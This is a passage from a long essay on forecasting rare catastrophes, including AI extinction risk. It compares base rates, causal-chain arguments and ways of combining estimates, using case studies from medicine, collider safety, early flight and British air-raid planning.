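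Commenters on the post defended breaking forecasts into stages. One who had forecast for the Good Judgment Project said that its top forecasters did this all the time. Another worried far more about people who are overconfident in crude models than about people who multiply too many cautious numbers. Several objected to Yudkowsky's other example, Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death so that they can be revived later, will work. The estimate used about 30 probabilities, and these readers could not see where Kaufman had made the errors in question. Kaufman had already revised it by removing steps that were almost sure to succeed, a sensible precaution with any long chain of probabilities.

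Silver's forecast is also weak evidence against well-made chains. The Advocate quotes his later admission that the early Trump figures were "subjective odds", or educated guesses, and did not come from a statistical model. None of the six links had the kind of evidence the insurer would look for.

A causal chain can also make an outcome look too likely, especially when the forecaster tells it as a story without multiplying the probabilities of its steps. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this with professional forecasters in a 1983 study. One group judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although two events together can never be more probable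 than one of them alone. The invasion gave the break a cause, which made it easier to imagine.

People are also said to skip multiplying the probabilities when given a plain list of independent steps. Van Gelder (2016) writes in *the multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* that Yudkowsky's analysis may help explain this. In ordinary life, someone who gets through the early stages is often the sort of person who will get through the later ones. Skipping the multiplication may then do little harm, but it becomes dangerous when the steps really are independent.

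Adding routes creates the opposite problem to adding links. A short forum post, *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, points out that slightly overrating each of many separate routes makes the total far too high. If ten routes each have a true chance of 1%, the total is about 10%, but a forecaster who gives each one 3% will get about 30%. The post adds that people rarely do this sum openly. They say that something could happen in many ways and leave the listener to feel that it must be likely. This error can affect arguments that a technology will be dangerous as well as arguments that some safeguard is bound to work.

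### When the argument itself is wrong

Even a chain of reasoning with good probability estimates may rest on a mistake that the estimates don't reflect. Ord and colleagues correct for this with the formula given earlier, which averages the risk if the argument is sound and the risk if it is flawed, weighted by the probability of each case.

Suppose a safety study estimates the chance of a disaster at 1 in a billion, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed. If the chance of disaster given a flaw is also 1 in 1,000, the possibility of error contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in a million. The total risk is just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the study's estimate.

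The same reasoning applies to an estimate by the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), he told an Oxford conference that the probability of a disaster was below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that such an estimate is wrong is far greater than 10⁻⁴⁰, so the number mostly reflects confidence that the argument is sound.

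A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received the scrutiny that leading ones do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in roughly 1% to 2% of cases, even though lives depend on it. Some errors come from omitted pathways. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years with a model that left out heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered.

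A long chain of reasoning is more likely to contain an error. In one safety argument for an earlier American collider, the estimated risk from an exotic kind of matter was under 2 in a billion a year, but the argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument. It had relied on the Earth's survival, which is a case of the survivorship problem. With the gap repaired, the estimated risk was below 1 in a trillion a year.

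Ord and colleagues still think causal arguments are useful, but recommend combining several that would fail for different reasons. Physicists argued that any black holes made at the Large Hadron Collider would evaporate at once. In case that was wrong, they argued that a black hole that did not evaporate could not shed its electric charge either, and that cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes without causing harm. As a further safeguard, they calculated that any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If three independent arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in a million. That chance is higher if the arguments share some of the same physics, because they are then not fully independent.

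The correction matters most for extreme numbers. With the error rates from the worked example, a calculated risk of 10% would fall only to 9.99%. The correction lowers estimates of near-certain disaster. If a causal argument makes a catastrophe 95% likely, but has a 30% chance of being flawed and the risk would be 5% if it were, the total risk is 68%. The correction raises the estimate for calculations that find almost no risk, such as the Manhattan Project's finding that a nuclear bomb would not set the atmosphere alight.

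The hardest term to estimate is the risk if the argument is flawed, and Ord and colleagues concede that few people have much idea what it should be for the collider. They also consider the objection that their method would forbid dropping a pencil, since any argument that pencils are safe could be wrong. They answer that no plausible mechanism connects pencils to the end of the world, so not dropping the pencil is just as likely to cause it. Estimating the risk if the argument is flawed therefore also depends partly on mechanism, although a forecaster with a decent reference class could take the number from that class instead.

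### What medicine has learned about mechanisms

Medicine offers a rare chance to check causal arguments, because doctors often act on them and researchers later measure the results. In *Interpreting causality in the health sciences* (2007), the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argue that to establish that one thing causes another in medicine, researchers normally need evidence that the two are correlated and evidence of a mechanism connecting them. This is now known as the Russo-Williamson thesis. Both kinds of evidence are needed because two things can be correlated when a third causes both, and a real mechanism can have no overall effect if another mechanism cancels it out.

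Ignaz Semmelweis's work is the standard hard case. In 1847 he had doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and deaths among mothers fell from about 11% in 1846 to about 1% in 1848. Many doctors were unconvinced, partly because no accepted theory explained how unwashed hands could cause childbed fever. Russo and Williamson can say that the claim was not yet established. Critics can answer that people die under a rule that leaves such results in doubt. Much of the disagreement goes away if establishing a claim takes more evidence than acting on it, since a hospital could sensibly have adopted handwashing long before anyone understood germs.

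Jeremy Howick and colleagues stress the opposite danger, that treatments with a convincing mechanism can fail in trials. In the most notorious case, heart attack survivors with frequent irregular extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats, so doctors prescribed them to prevent deaths. An American trial then compared the drugs with a placebo in about 1,500 patients. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, against 26 of the 743 on the placebo. The causal model left out another effect of the drugs, which could apparently trigger fatal rhythms themselves.

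In *Evidence-based mechanistic reasoning* (2010), Howick, Paul Glasziou and Jeffrey Aronson argue that doctors can use mechanisms as evidence if a chain without gaps links the treatment to an outcome patients care about, and if the reasoning allows for the body's complexity and unpredictable responses. Few proposals meet that standard. Michael Hay and colleagues (2014) found that only about one in ten drugs entering human trials were approved, although companies rarely begin trials without a causal story and encouraging laboratory results. This is a low base rate for causal arguments, but it overstates their weakness a little because companies also drop drugs for commercial reasons. The rate could be better for arguments about engineered devices, since machines may be more predictable than bodies.

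Forecasters cannot run a trial of a global catastrophe, but they can check which links in an argument have been tested. Before the heart trial, doctors had good evidence that the drugs reduced extra beats but no trial evidence that reducing extra beats would reduce deaths, which is where the argument failed.

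## Two further views: combine the methods, or give no number

Few forecasters rely only on base rates or only on mechanistic arguments. Even Tetlock adjusts base rates for the details of a case, and Meehl allowed exceptions to statistical predictions for decisive facts such as a broken leg. Forecasters who use both methods have to decide how to combine them. Others think neither method can support a number for something as unfamiliar as an AI catastrophe, so combining them doesn't help.

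### Start with the base rate, then adjust

Econlib's *Outside First* (2015) quotes an example from *Superforecasting*, the 2015 book by Tetlock and Dan Gardner. Someone who knows a lot about the Renzetti family has to guess whether they own a pet. A superforecaster would first look up the share of American households with pets, about 62%, and then adjust it up or down using the family's details. The order matters because people tend to adjust too little from the first number they consider, so it is better to take that number from recorded frequencies.

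In Kokotajlo's summary of the book's fuller method, the forecaster breaks the question into parts, finds base rates for them where possible, and adjusts those rates cautiously. The forecaster then looks for other people's views and repeats the process until further work is no longer worthwhile. The final forecast should draw on several models, reference classes and experts.

The book's appendix, which a LessWrong user transcribed as *Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters*, adds that the best forecasters often change their estimates in small steps, such as from 40% to 35%, but make large changes when the evidence is strong. It gives no rule for how much to change an estimate, because Tetlock and Gardner regard merging different views as an art. One reader complained that most of the advice is to find the right balance between two extremes, with little help on where that balance lies.

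Good Judgment's *Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting* describes these habits as "experimentally demonstrated" to improve accuracy. But the experiments tested an hour of training that covered many habits together, so they are good evidence for the training as a whole and much weaker evidence that starting from the base rate works better than starting from the details.

### How far to move

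Bayes' rule gives an exact answer if the forecaster can estimate a likelihood ratio:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose the base rate for a new technology having some dangerous mechanism is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. Researchers then run a test and get a result ten times more likely if the mechanism is real than if it isn't. The odds become 10 to 99, which is a probability of 10/109, or about 9%.

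Among 10,000 such technologies, 100 would have the mechanism and 9,900 would not. If the test gives this result for half of the first group and 5% of the second, it picks out 50 dangerous technologies and 495 harmless ones, so about 9% of those it picks out are dangerous. Many people expect a much higher figure. By the same rule, a result ten times more probable if the mechanism is absent would lower the initial 1% probability to about 0.1%.

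The rule is only as reliable as its inputs. Under the priors compared earlier, the chance of disaster in the next case after 80 safe ones ranges from 0.01% to 1.2%. A likelihood ratio of 10 raises those estimates to 0.1% and 11%, which are about as far apart in relative terms as before.

A second test with the same likelihood ratio would lift the 9% to about 50%, but only if it could fail for different reasons. If both tests rely on the same faulty instrument, the second adds almost nothing. The same applies to experts. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a LessWrong post, describes two experts who start at 50%, study separate evidence and each arrive at 25%. Each expert's evidence is 3 to 1 against the claim, which makes 9 to 1 together, so someone who hears both should go down to 10%, lower than either expert's figure. If the experts had started at 10% and each risen to 25%, the combined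 answer would be 50%. A forecaster who sees only the two final figures can't tell which case applies.

### Several reference classes at once

When several reference classes fit, a forecaster can use all of them. Muehlhauser's *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) illustrates this with a visitor to San Francisco choosing a restaurant. The visitor checks online reviews, asks a friend, and remembers usually liking Asian food. The visitor weights each source by how well it tends to predict enjoyment, and together they favour a Thai restaurant. Then somebody offers the visitor a fruit containing miraculin, a substance that makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour. The reviews don't cover that situation, but anyone who knows what miraculin does should expect to enjoy the meal less after eating the fruit.

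The fruit is another broken-leg case, since the visitor can confirm the cause and knows its effect. Muehlhauser's example from technology is less clear-cut. The speed of individual processors rose for decades, then stalled around 2004 because the chips used too much power and got too hot. Muehlhauser treats this as a case where physical reasoning beat the trend. A researcher Muehlhauser asked to check the semiconductor industry's roadmaps found that the industry had identified the main obstacles well in advance and dated them accurately. But the researcher found nobody who had predicted the stall, and the roadmaps of 2001 to 2005 still listed speeds that proved far too high. The industry described those figures as targets. The engineers understood the obstacle but did not know whether they would find a way round it.

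### Averaging probabilities or averaging odds

When a forecaster has two finished estimates and wants one number, the simplest method is to average the probabilities. The main alternative is to convert them to odds and take the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. For 10% and 1%, the odds are 1 to 9 and 1 to 99, and their geometric mean is about 1 to 30, a probability of 3.2%. The last row of the table uses the final estimates of the sceptics and the concerned group in Rosenberg and colleagues' study.

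| Two estimates | Average of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 1% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 10% and 0.1% | 5.05% | 1.0% |
| 10% and 0.0001% | 5.0% | 0.03% |
| 20% and 0.12% | 10.1% | 1.7% |

Lowering the smaller estimate from one in a thousand to one in a million barely changes the average of the probabilities but greatly reduces their geometric mean. That sensitivity helps if the person giving the extreme figure has good reason for it, but is dangerous if that person is careless.

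Evidence from forecasting contests favours averaging odds rather than probabilities. Ville Satopää and colleagues (2014) found that the geometric mean of odds beat both the average probability and the median on forecasts by 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. On about 850 resolved questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.116, against 0.122 for the average probability, when recent forecasts were given more weight. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. Without that weighting the scores were 0.130 and 0.138, so the weighting mattered more than the choice of formula.

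Those contests pooled many people's forecasts of fairly ordinary events. A base rate and a causal model of a catastrophe are more like rival accounts, at most one of which may be right. If a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that a base rate of 1% is the right guide and a 10% chance that a causal model giving 50% is, the overall probability is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5.9%. Ord and colleagues use the same calculation for flawed arguments, and it requires averaging probabilities. *Average probabilities, not log odds* adds that averaging odds can produce inconsistent results. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives each event about 32.5%, so the three probabilities add up to about 97% rather than 100%.

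Neither formula works in every case. Suppose three players are dealt a jack, a queen and a king, one card each, and the king wins. The first two players, who can see only their own cards, are each asked how likely the third is to win. If both answer 50%, neither has the king, so the third player is certain to win. Any average of their answers would be 50%.

Kokotajlo has a different objection to mixing methods. According to *Taboo "Outside View"*, many people think the right procedure is to apply some "outside view" methods, add "inside view" methods if they feel expert enough, and take a weighted sum using intuitive weights. Kokotajlo, who admits to having done this, says it is neither Tetlock's advice nor what the tournaments showed. The choice of weights can determine the answer. With equal weights, the 1% and 50% in the earlier example would average 25.5%, more than four times the 5.9%.

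The objection is a little too strong, since Tetlock's own method ends by combining several models and relies on judgment to do so. But Tetlock's forecasters started from real reference classes and could learn from their scores when their judgment was poor. Someone weighting arguments about an unprecedented catastrophe gets no such feedback.

### The argument for giving no number

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists who later wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, think governments should ignore estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. In their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they do not object to such forecasts as research or as a guide for private decisions. But they argue that a government that restricts what people may do has to justify itself to those who disagree, and so must explain where its numbers came from.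 They see three ways to do that.

Induction, or estimating from past cases, works well enough for car accidents, where an insurer who chose a different set of drivers might get an answer 20% higher or lower. It is harder for political events, though Tetlock has defended using reference classes even for a Greek exit from the euro, which could count as a failed negotiation or a withdrawal from a treaty. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is much harder still for human extinction caused by AI. They argue that none of the cases people have compared it with (animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents) shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

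Deduction means calculating from a theory of how the event would happen. It works for asteroids and combines well with counting there. Astronomers can estimate how often large impacts occur by extrapolating from the thousands of small ones they have seen. Physicists use data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin farming worldwide. No comparable theory exists for AI. Some forecasters assume that a general AI would need about as much computation as a human brain, but that assumption is much less certain than the physics of impacts and is irrelevant to whether people would lose control of it.

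The remaining method is personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which specialists and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The 75th-percentile estimate among AI experts was 12%, at least a hundred times the 25th-percentile estimate among superforecasters. The written explanations contained ordinary speculation and few quantitative models.

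Narayanan and Kapoor question whether forecasters can earn trust through their records on other questions, because, as noted earlier, overrating rare events hardly worsens a forecaster's score. To measure the problem, they imagine two forecasters who know every true probability, one of whom never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, an organiser using the Brier score would need about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the other forecaster would score better.

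That number depends on the set-up, in which the two people answer different questions and few of the questions are about rare events. If all the questions were about rare events, the 300 or so mentioned earlier would be enough to cast doubt on forecasts of 1%. Casting doubt on forecasts of 0.01% would take about 30,000 questions, and nobody has that many comparable catastrophes to ask about.

They also suspect that the estimates run high, because people worried about AI are more likely to become AI safety researchers or forecasters. They leave aside reasons the estimates might run low because, they argue, people who want to restrict AI must prove their case. But who has the burden of proof doesn't affect whether the estimates are accurate.

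### Whether the numbers help anyone decide

Even a careful forecaster may estimate the wrong thing. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) discusses the popular shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will end in disaster. Harford, an economist and journalist, says people make predictions for many reasons, including small talk, attention and reputation, and only sometimes to make better decisions. He gives the example of a mainframe computer maker that carefully forecast world demand for computing power. The forecast might have been perfectly accurate, but the company had given little thought to whether that power would be in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Harford doubts that swapping estimates of doom is a good way to start a conversation about regulating AI. He is more hopeful about forecasts of smaller losses, which a new project by Tetlock and others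 has automated, because people can check them and they may give clues about larger losses.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a related problem. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth and engineers were sure to deflect it, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but the engineers would still need to deflect it. A single probability of catastrophe already includes a guess about how people will respond, so a government judging a policy needs two probabilities, one with the policy and one without.

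Numbers can also mislead the people who hear them. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, notes that most probabilities the public meets, such as rain forecasts and the odds for surgery, come from an established procedure, so people assume the same when an AI researcher says there is a 20% chance of extinction. Valentine compares this to a financial adviser who puts the chance of ruin at 0.05% and later admits it was a guess. Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, argues that computer models can also lend a forecast "illusory objectivity". Recht cites *The Limits to Growth*, which used a simulation in the 1970s to support warnings of environmental collapse, as an earlier example.

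### Replies from people who give numbers

Describing risk in words has the same problem. When Richards Heuer, who wrote about intelligence analysis, asked 23 NATO officers what probability they attached to various phrases, their answers differed widely. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith calls his own probabilities unstable and subjective, but he gives them because he thinks they convey his view better than a phrase like "significant risk" and make it easier for others to say where they disagree.

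Defenders also argue that numbers make people accountable. Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and another puts it at one in a million. The first gives an 80% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down the American power grid for a day, and the second gives 1%. If the attack happens, it favours the first person's general view of AI by 80 to 1. The second person should then raise their estimate of catastrophe, though not above one in 10,000 if their original numbers were consistent. If the two had only called the risks "serious" and "negligible", the attack could not have contradicted either of them.

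Forecasters can also use numbers to record changes of mind. In December 2021, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. Their forecast was 45% in late January and jumped to 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. This shows that a regularly updated number can be useful, but the invasion came within weeks and everyone could see it. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a paper on designing tournaments about such risks, accepts that long-range accuracy soon falls to chance. It predicts that the most useful forecasters will be those who revise short-range beliefs quickly enough to guide small changes in policy.

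The strongest reply is that a government still has to decide what to do even if it declines to give a number. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that when doing nothing is one of the options, people have to choose using rough and disputed probabilities because they have nothing better. Suppose a rule would cost $10 billion and halve the chance of a disaster costing $20 trillion. The rule is worth its cost if the chance of the disaster is above 0.1%. A government that cares only about expected cost and rejects the rule is acting as though the chance is lower than that, even if it has never written down a figure.

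Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a wide range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Where such policies exist, nobody needs to settle the number. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Another reader asked how they could know that if the risk is so uncertain, and thought policies should also work if the risk is high. A policy that does well when the risk is negligible may do far too little when it is 10%, so someone still has to judge how likely the high figure is. They can avoid false precision by calculating the threshold, as in the example, and arguing only about whether the risk is above or below it.

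### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement among the four views is about values, such as how much proof a government should need before it restricts people. Much of the rest depends on questions that evidence could help answer.

How well each method has done on technologies that were new at the time should affect how far a mechanistic argument moves a prior. Suppose people had made similarly convincing arguments for 8 in 10 of the dangers that proved real and 4 in 10 of those that did not. Such an argument would then have a likelihood ratio of 2 and would raise a 1% prior to only 2%. If they had made such arguments for just 1 in 10 of the false dangers, the ratio would be 8 and the prior would rise to about 7.5%. Nobody has a complete list of past arguments, partly because people mostly remember the famous successes and failures, but individual cases can still show what the better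 arguments had in common.

It also matters whether advanced AI has a usable reference class. Tetlock and Gardner hold that uniqueness is a matter of degree, while Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI extinction too unusual for comparison to yield a number. Several people could test this by building reference classes independently and comparing the resulting rates. Reference-class forecasting would be a reasonable start if the rates differed by a factor of two, but if they differed by a factor of a thousand, the forecast would depend mostly on the choice of class.

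The last question is how far researchers have tested the links in the causal arguments about AI, both those that predict disaster and those that predict safety. Testing one link may leave most of the uncertainty in place. If a chain has two links, each with a 30% chance of holding, the overall probability is 9%. If experiments showed that the first link was almost certain to hold, the total would rise to about 30%, and only evidence about the second link could raise it further.

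## Flight: impossibility arguments, failed attempts and air-raid estimates

At the end of the nineteenth century, sceptics of heavier-than-air flight could point to generations of failed attempts and to physics that seemed to explain the failures. The best-known sceptics used both arguments, and they were wrong about whether such flight was possible. Once aeroplanes existed, governments also had to judge how much harm they could do. British planners used the record of earlier raids to estimate how many people bombers would kill in the next war, and expected about ten times as many deaths as occurred.

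### A fifty-pound limit

In his 1885 Popular Science Monthly article *Flying-Machines*, Mather admitted that the path to flight was "strewed with wrecks" and that many people thought it led only to the almshouse or the asylum. Joseph Le Conte, a geologist at the University of California, answered in the same magazine in 1888 with what he believed was a proof that a flying machine was impossible.

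If an animal doubles in every dimension, its weight grows eightfold, because weight follows volume. The strength of its muscles depends on their cross-section and grows only fourfold. Flight therefore gets harder with size, and beyond some weight it becomes impossible. Le Conte estimated that weight from birds. Living birds much heavier than fifty pounds, such as the ostrich, cannot fly. He thought no engineer could match the efficiency of an animal's body, and he concluded that a machine could not carry an engine, its fuel and a pilot, which together would weigh several hundred pounds.

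The geometry is a mechanistic argument, but it shows only that a weight limit exists. The fifty-pound figure comes from living animals, and it applies to machines only if they have to fly as animals do. That reference class was too narrow even for animals, since many palaeontologists think the largest extinct flying reptiles weighed 200 kilograms or more.

Le Conte revised his view in 1894, after Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, published measurements of the force of air on moving plates. Le Conte now saw that his argument had left out two differences between birds and machines. A bird's wing has to both hold the bird up and drive it forward, while a machine can have a fixed wing for support and a separate propeller for thrust. An engine can also burn fuel much faster than an animal's body can.

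### Newcomb's two machines

The eminent American astronomer Simon Newcomb repeated the scaling argument in *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901). He compared two flying machines that are identical except that one is twice as large in every dimension. The larger machine weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing surface, and its engine is more than four but less than eight times as powerful. Newcomb concluded that the first machine to succeed would be the smallest possible one, that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect, and that carrying a person would require "some new metal or some new force".

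The comparison assumes a fixed design and leaves out speed. Lift grows with the square of speed, so the larger machine can support its extra weight by flying about 41% faster (1.41² is about 2). If the two machines are equally streamlined, drag rises in proportion to weight, so the larger one needs about 11 times the power (8 × 1.41), or 41% more per pound. In general, the power needed per pound grows with the sixth root of the weight.

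This penalty is small. A 750-pound machine, about the weight of the Wright brothers' 1903 machine with its pilot, needs about 57% more power per pound than one at Le Conte's fifty pounds (a factor of 15^(1/6)). Engines had improved by far more than that. The engineer Octave Chanute told a Chicago audience in 1901 that the lightest steam engine of fifteen years before had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower, while steam engines now weighed as little as 10 and petrol engines 12.5 to 15.

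Larger machines also need stronger parts. Newcomb pictured a wing as a solid sheet and wanted a metal so stiff that a piece 20 metres square and a millimetre thick would not bend. Chanute had already avoided that problem in the 1890s with a glider built like a bridge truss, with struts and wires holding two light surfaces rigid. The Wrights built their machine the same way from wood, cloth and wire.

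One of Newcomb's predictions was false when he made it, because an unmanned steam-powered model of Langley's, weighing about 25 pounds, had already flown more than half a mile over the Potomac River in May 1896. Newcomb was more accurate about airships, inferring that they would never become ordinary carriers of passengers and freight because a balloon of any design must displace air weighing as much as itself and its load. The same kind of reasoning failed for heavier-than-air machines because their limits depended on how people built them.

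### A wonder long sought

Newcomb argued from history as well as from scaling. A popular reply to skeptics was that so many wonders had come to pass that nothing was impossible. Newcomb thought this reasoning unsound for "a wonder long sought and never found". He argued that someone asked in 1800 to imagine the coming century would probably have named the flying machine, but not the railway, the telegraph or the telephone. People had not solved the problems they had worked on longest. Mathematicians, for example, had tried for two thousand years to construct a square equal in area to a given circle before they proved that it could not be done.

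This is a base-rate argument, and a better one than the optimists', because Newcomb chose a class that at least resembled the case. But his class mixed permanent impossibilities, such as squaring the circle, with failures whose causes could be removed. Failures to fly with an engine weighing 60 pounds per horsepower are weak evidence about flight with an engine weighing 12, because the obstacle that caused them has mostly gone. To separate the two kinds, a forecaster has to ask why earlier attempts failed, and Newcomb answered that question with his faulty scaling argument. His base-rate and scaling arguments therefore gave him less independent support than they appeared to.

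The New York Times made a cruder use of the past on 9 October 1903, after Langley's full-sized machine had crashed on launch. *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly For A Million Years* (Funnell, 2025) quotes the editorial, whose writer supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings might take a thousand years to become a good flier, and a bird with none ten thousand. Mathematicians and mechanics might then produce a working machine in one to ten million years, provided they could also overcome the poor strength of materials for their weight. The Wrights flew 69 days later. The numbers for birds were guesses, and nothing justified multiplying them by a thousand. Engineers, unlike evolution, also work towards a goal and can measure a failure and try something else the next week.

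The sceptics' arguments still did harm after the Wrights had flown. Kelly (1955), in *They Wouldn't Believe The Wrights Had Flown*, quotes Newcomb's claim of October 1903 that a pilot who stopped in the air would fall "a dead mass". The German engineer Otto Lilienthal had disproved this in the 1890s by making some two thousand glides without an engine. Editors read Newcomb, though few members of the public did. By October 1905 Wilbur Wright had flown 24 miles over a cow pasture near Dayton, Ohio, beside a public road and a tram line. Tram passengers went to the Dayton Daily News to ask why it had printed nothing. Its city editor later told Kelly, "We just didn't believe it." A forecaster who treats an argument as a proof gives the outcome a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise.

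### Measuring the lift

The Wrights also worked from a causal model, but they could test its numbers with a glider. *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901), a lecture Wilbur Wright gave to engineers in Chicago, divided the problem into wings, power, and balance and steering. He thought inventors had largely solved the first two. A machine of 8,000 pounds had already lifted itself, but nobody could balance or steer it. Lilienthal had understood the importance of balance, but he spent only about five hours in the air over five years before a fall killed him in 1896. The sceptics had concentrated on weight and power, which were close to solved, and said much less about control.

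The brothers expected to have little trouble with wings, because they could calculate the lift from a standard equation:

lift = k × S × V² × C

Here S is the wing area in square feet and V is the speed of the air in miles per hour. The constant k is the force in pounds on a flat plate of one square foot facing a one-mile-per-hour wind. C is the ratio of the wing's lift to the force on a flat plate of the same area, and depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind. The brothers took C from Lilienthal's tables and set k to 0.005, a value the English engineer John Smeaton had published in the eighteenth century.

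The Wright brothers' 1900 glider should have carried a man in a wind of about 21 miles per hour at an angle of 3 degrees, but it needed about 25 miles per hour and an angle nearer 20 degrees. Wilbur Wright suspected that the wing was too flat, that the cloth leaked air, or that Lilienthal's tables were somewhat wrong. So in 1901 the brothers built a larger glider with a more deeply curved wing, but it did no better. According to NASA, it produced only a third of the predicted lift.

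The brothers then tested the equation. They laid a bicycle wheel flat on the front of a bicycle and mounted a small curved wing and a flat plate on its rim, positioned so that the forces on them would cancel if Lilienthal's figures were right. When they rode through Dayton, the wheel turned, so the wing was lifting less than predicted. The test was too rough to show how much less, so they built a wind tunnel and tested up to 200 small wing shapes in it that autumn. They also worked out from their glider flights that k was about 0.0033. NASA calculates a modern value of 0.00327. Published values at the time ranged from 0.0027 to 0.005, according to NASA, and the brothers had been using the highest.

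The wrong constant explains only part of the shortfall. The 1901 glider had 308 square feet of wing, and the brothers meant it to lift 250 pounds, pilot included, in a wind of 15 miles per hour. With k at 0.005, the force on a flat plate would be 0.005 × 308 × 15², or 347 pounds, so the wing needed a lift coefficient C of about 0.72. With k at 0.0033 and the same C, the plate force falls to 229 pounds and the lift to 165. The glider actually produced about 83 pounds, a third of the intended lift.

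| | Lift in pounds |
|---|---|
| Predicted with k = 0.005 | 250 |
| Predicted with k = 0.0033 | 165 |
| Measured | about 83 |

Correcting k therefore accounts for 85 of the 167 missing pounds, or about half. Even with the right constant, the wing gave only half the lift the equation predicted. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Further Gliding and Wind Tunnel Experiments* attributes the rest of the shortfall to the wings. Their proportions differed from those of the wing Lilienthal had tested, and the brothers had not corrected for this. Short, broad wings lift less than long, narrow ones at the same angle. Lilienthal's curve was also inefficient, but his tables, which Wilbur had blamed in his Chicago lecture, turned out to be largely correct.

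The Wrights' model contained a wrong constant and omitted a correction, and their first explanations for its failure were mostly mistaken. It was no less prone to error than Newcomb's. But because it predicted the lift of a particular wing at a particular speed, the error showed up within a day's flying and the brothers could trace it step by step. The glider they designed from the new data in 1902 overcame the problem.

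### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

Knowing the mechanism did not help Wilbur Wright predict when people would fly. In a speech in Paris in 1908, he recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew two years later. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission gives his forecast as "not within our lifetime", while Orville remembered him saying a thousand years. All these versions date from after the brothers succeeded, so they may be exaggerated. But they agree that he was very pessimistic when he left North Carolina in August 1901, not knowing why his glider would not lift. By 18 September he was telling engineers in Chicago that the age of flying machines would arrive once someone solved balance and steering.

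A base rate would not have done better. The English inventor George Cayley sketched a fixed-wing aeroplane in 1799. A forecaster in 1901 who counted each year since then as a failed attempt and applied Laplace's rule would have given about a 2% chance of success by 1903, and even odds only after another century. This method treats success as equally likely in 1810 and 1900, although only the later inventors had light engines and practice in gliders. Wilbur took an unexplained shortfall to mean that flight was decades away, but a few months of indoor tests were enough to correct the shortfall. The fall in engine weight would probably have been the best guide to timing, because it measured progress on one obstacle, though it could not have shown how long the problem of balance would take to solve.

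### Fifty casualties a ton

German bombers attacked Britain in the First World War, so by the 1920s there was a record of the harm, most of it from a single year. *Air raid casualties in the first world war* (2015) reports that a squadron that began its campaign in May 1917 killed 836 people in 52 raids, including 162 people in London on one day in June. The Air Staff, who ran the Royal Air Force, wanted a casualty rate that planners could multiply by the weight of bombs an enemy might drop.

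*The Expected Attack*, the opening chapter of Titmuss's (1950) official history *Problems of Social Policy*, shows how much the Air Staff's casualty estimates depended on which raids they counted. Raids on the whole country during the First World War had caused 16 casualties, killed or injured, per ton of bombs. The 16 night raids on London by aeroplane in 1917 and 1918 had caused 52 per ton, and the two daytime raids had caused 121. In 1924 the Air Staff settled on 50 per ton for densely populated areas and assumed that a third of the casualties would die. They expected an enemy to attack cities, so city raids were a reasonable reference class.

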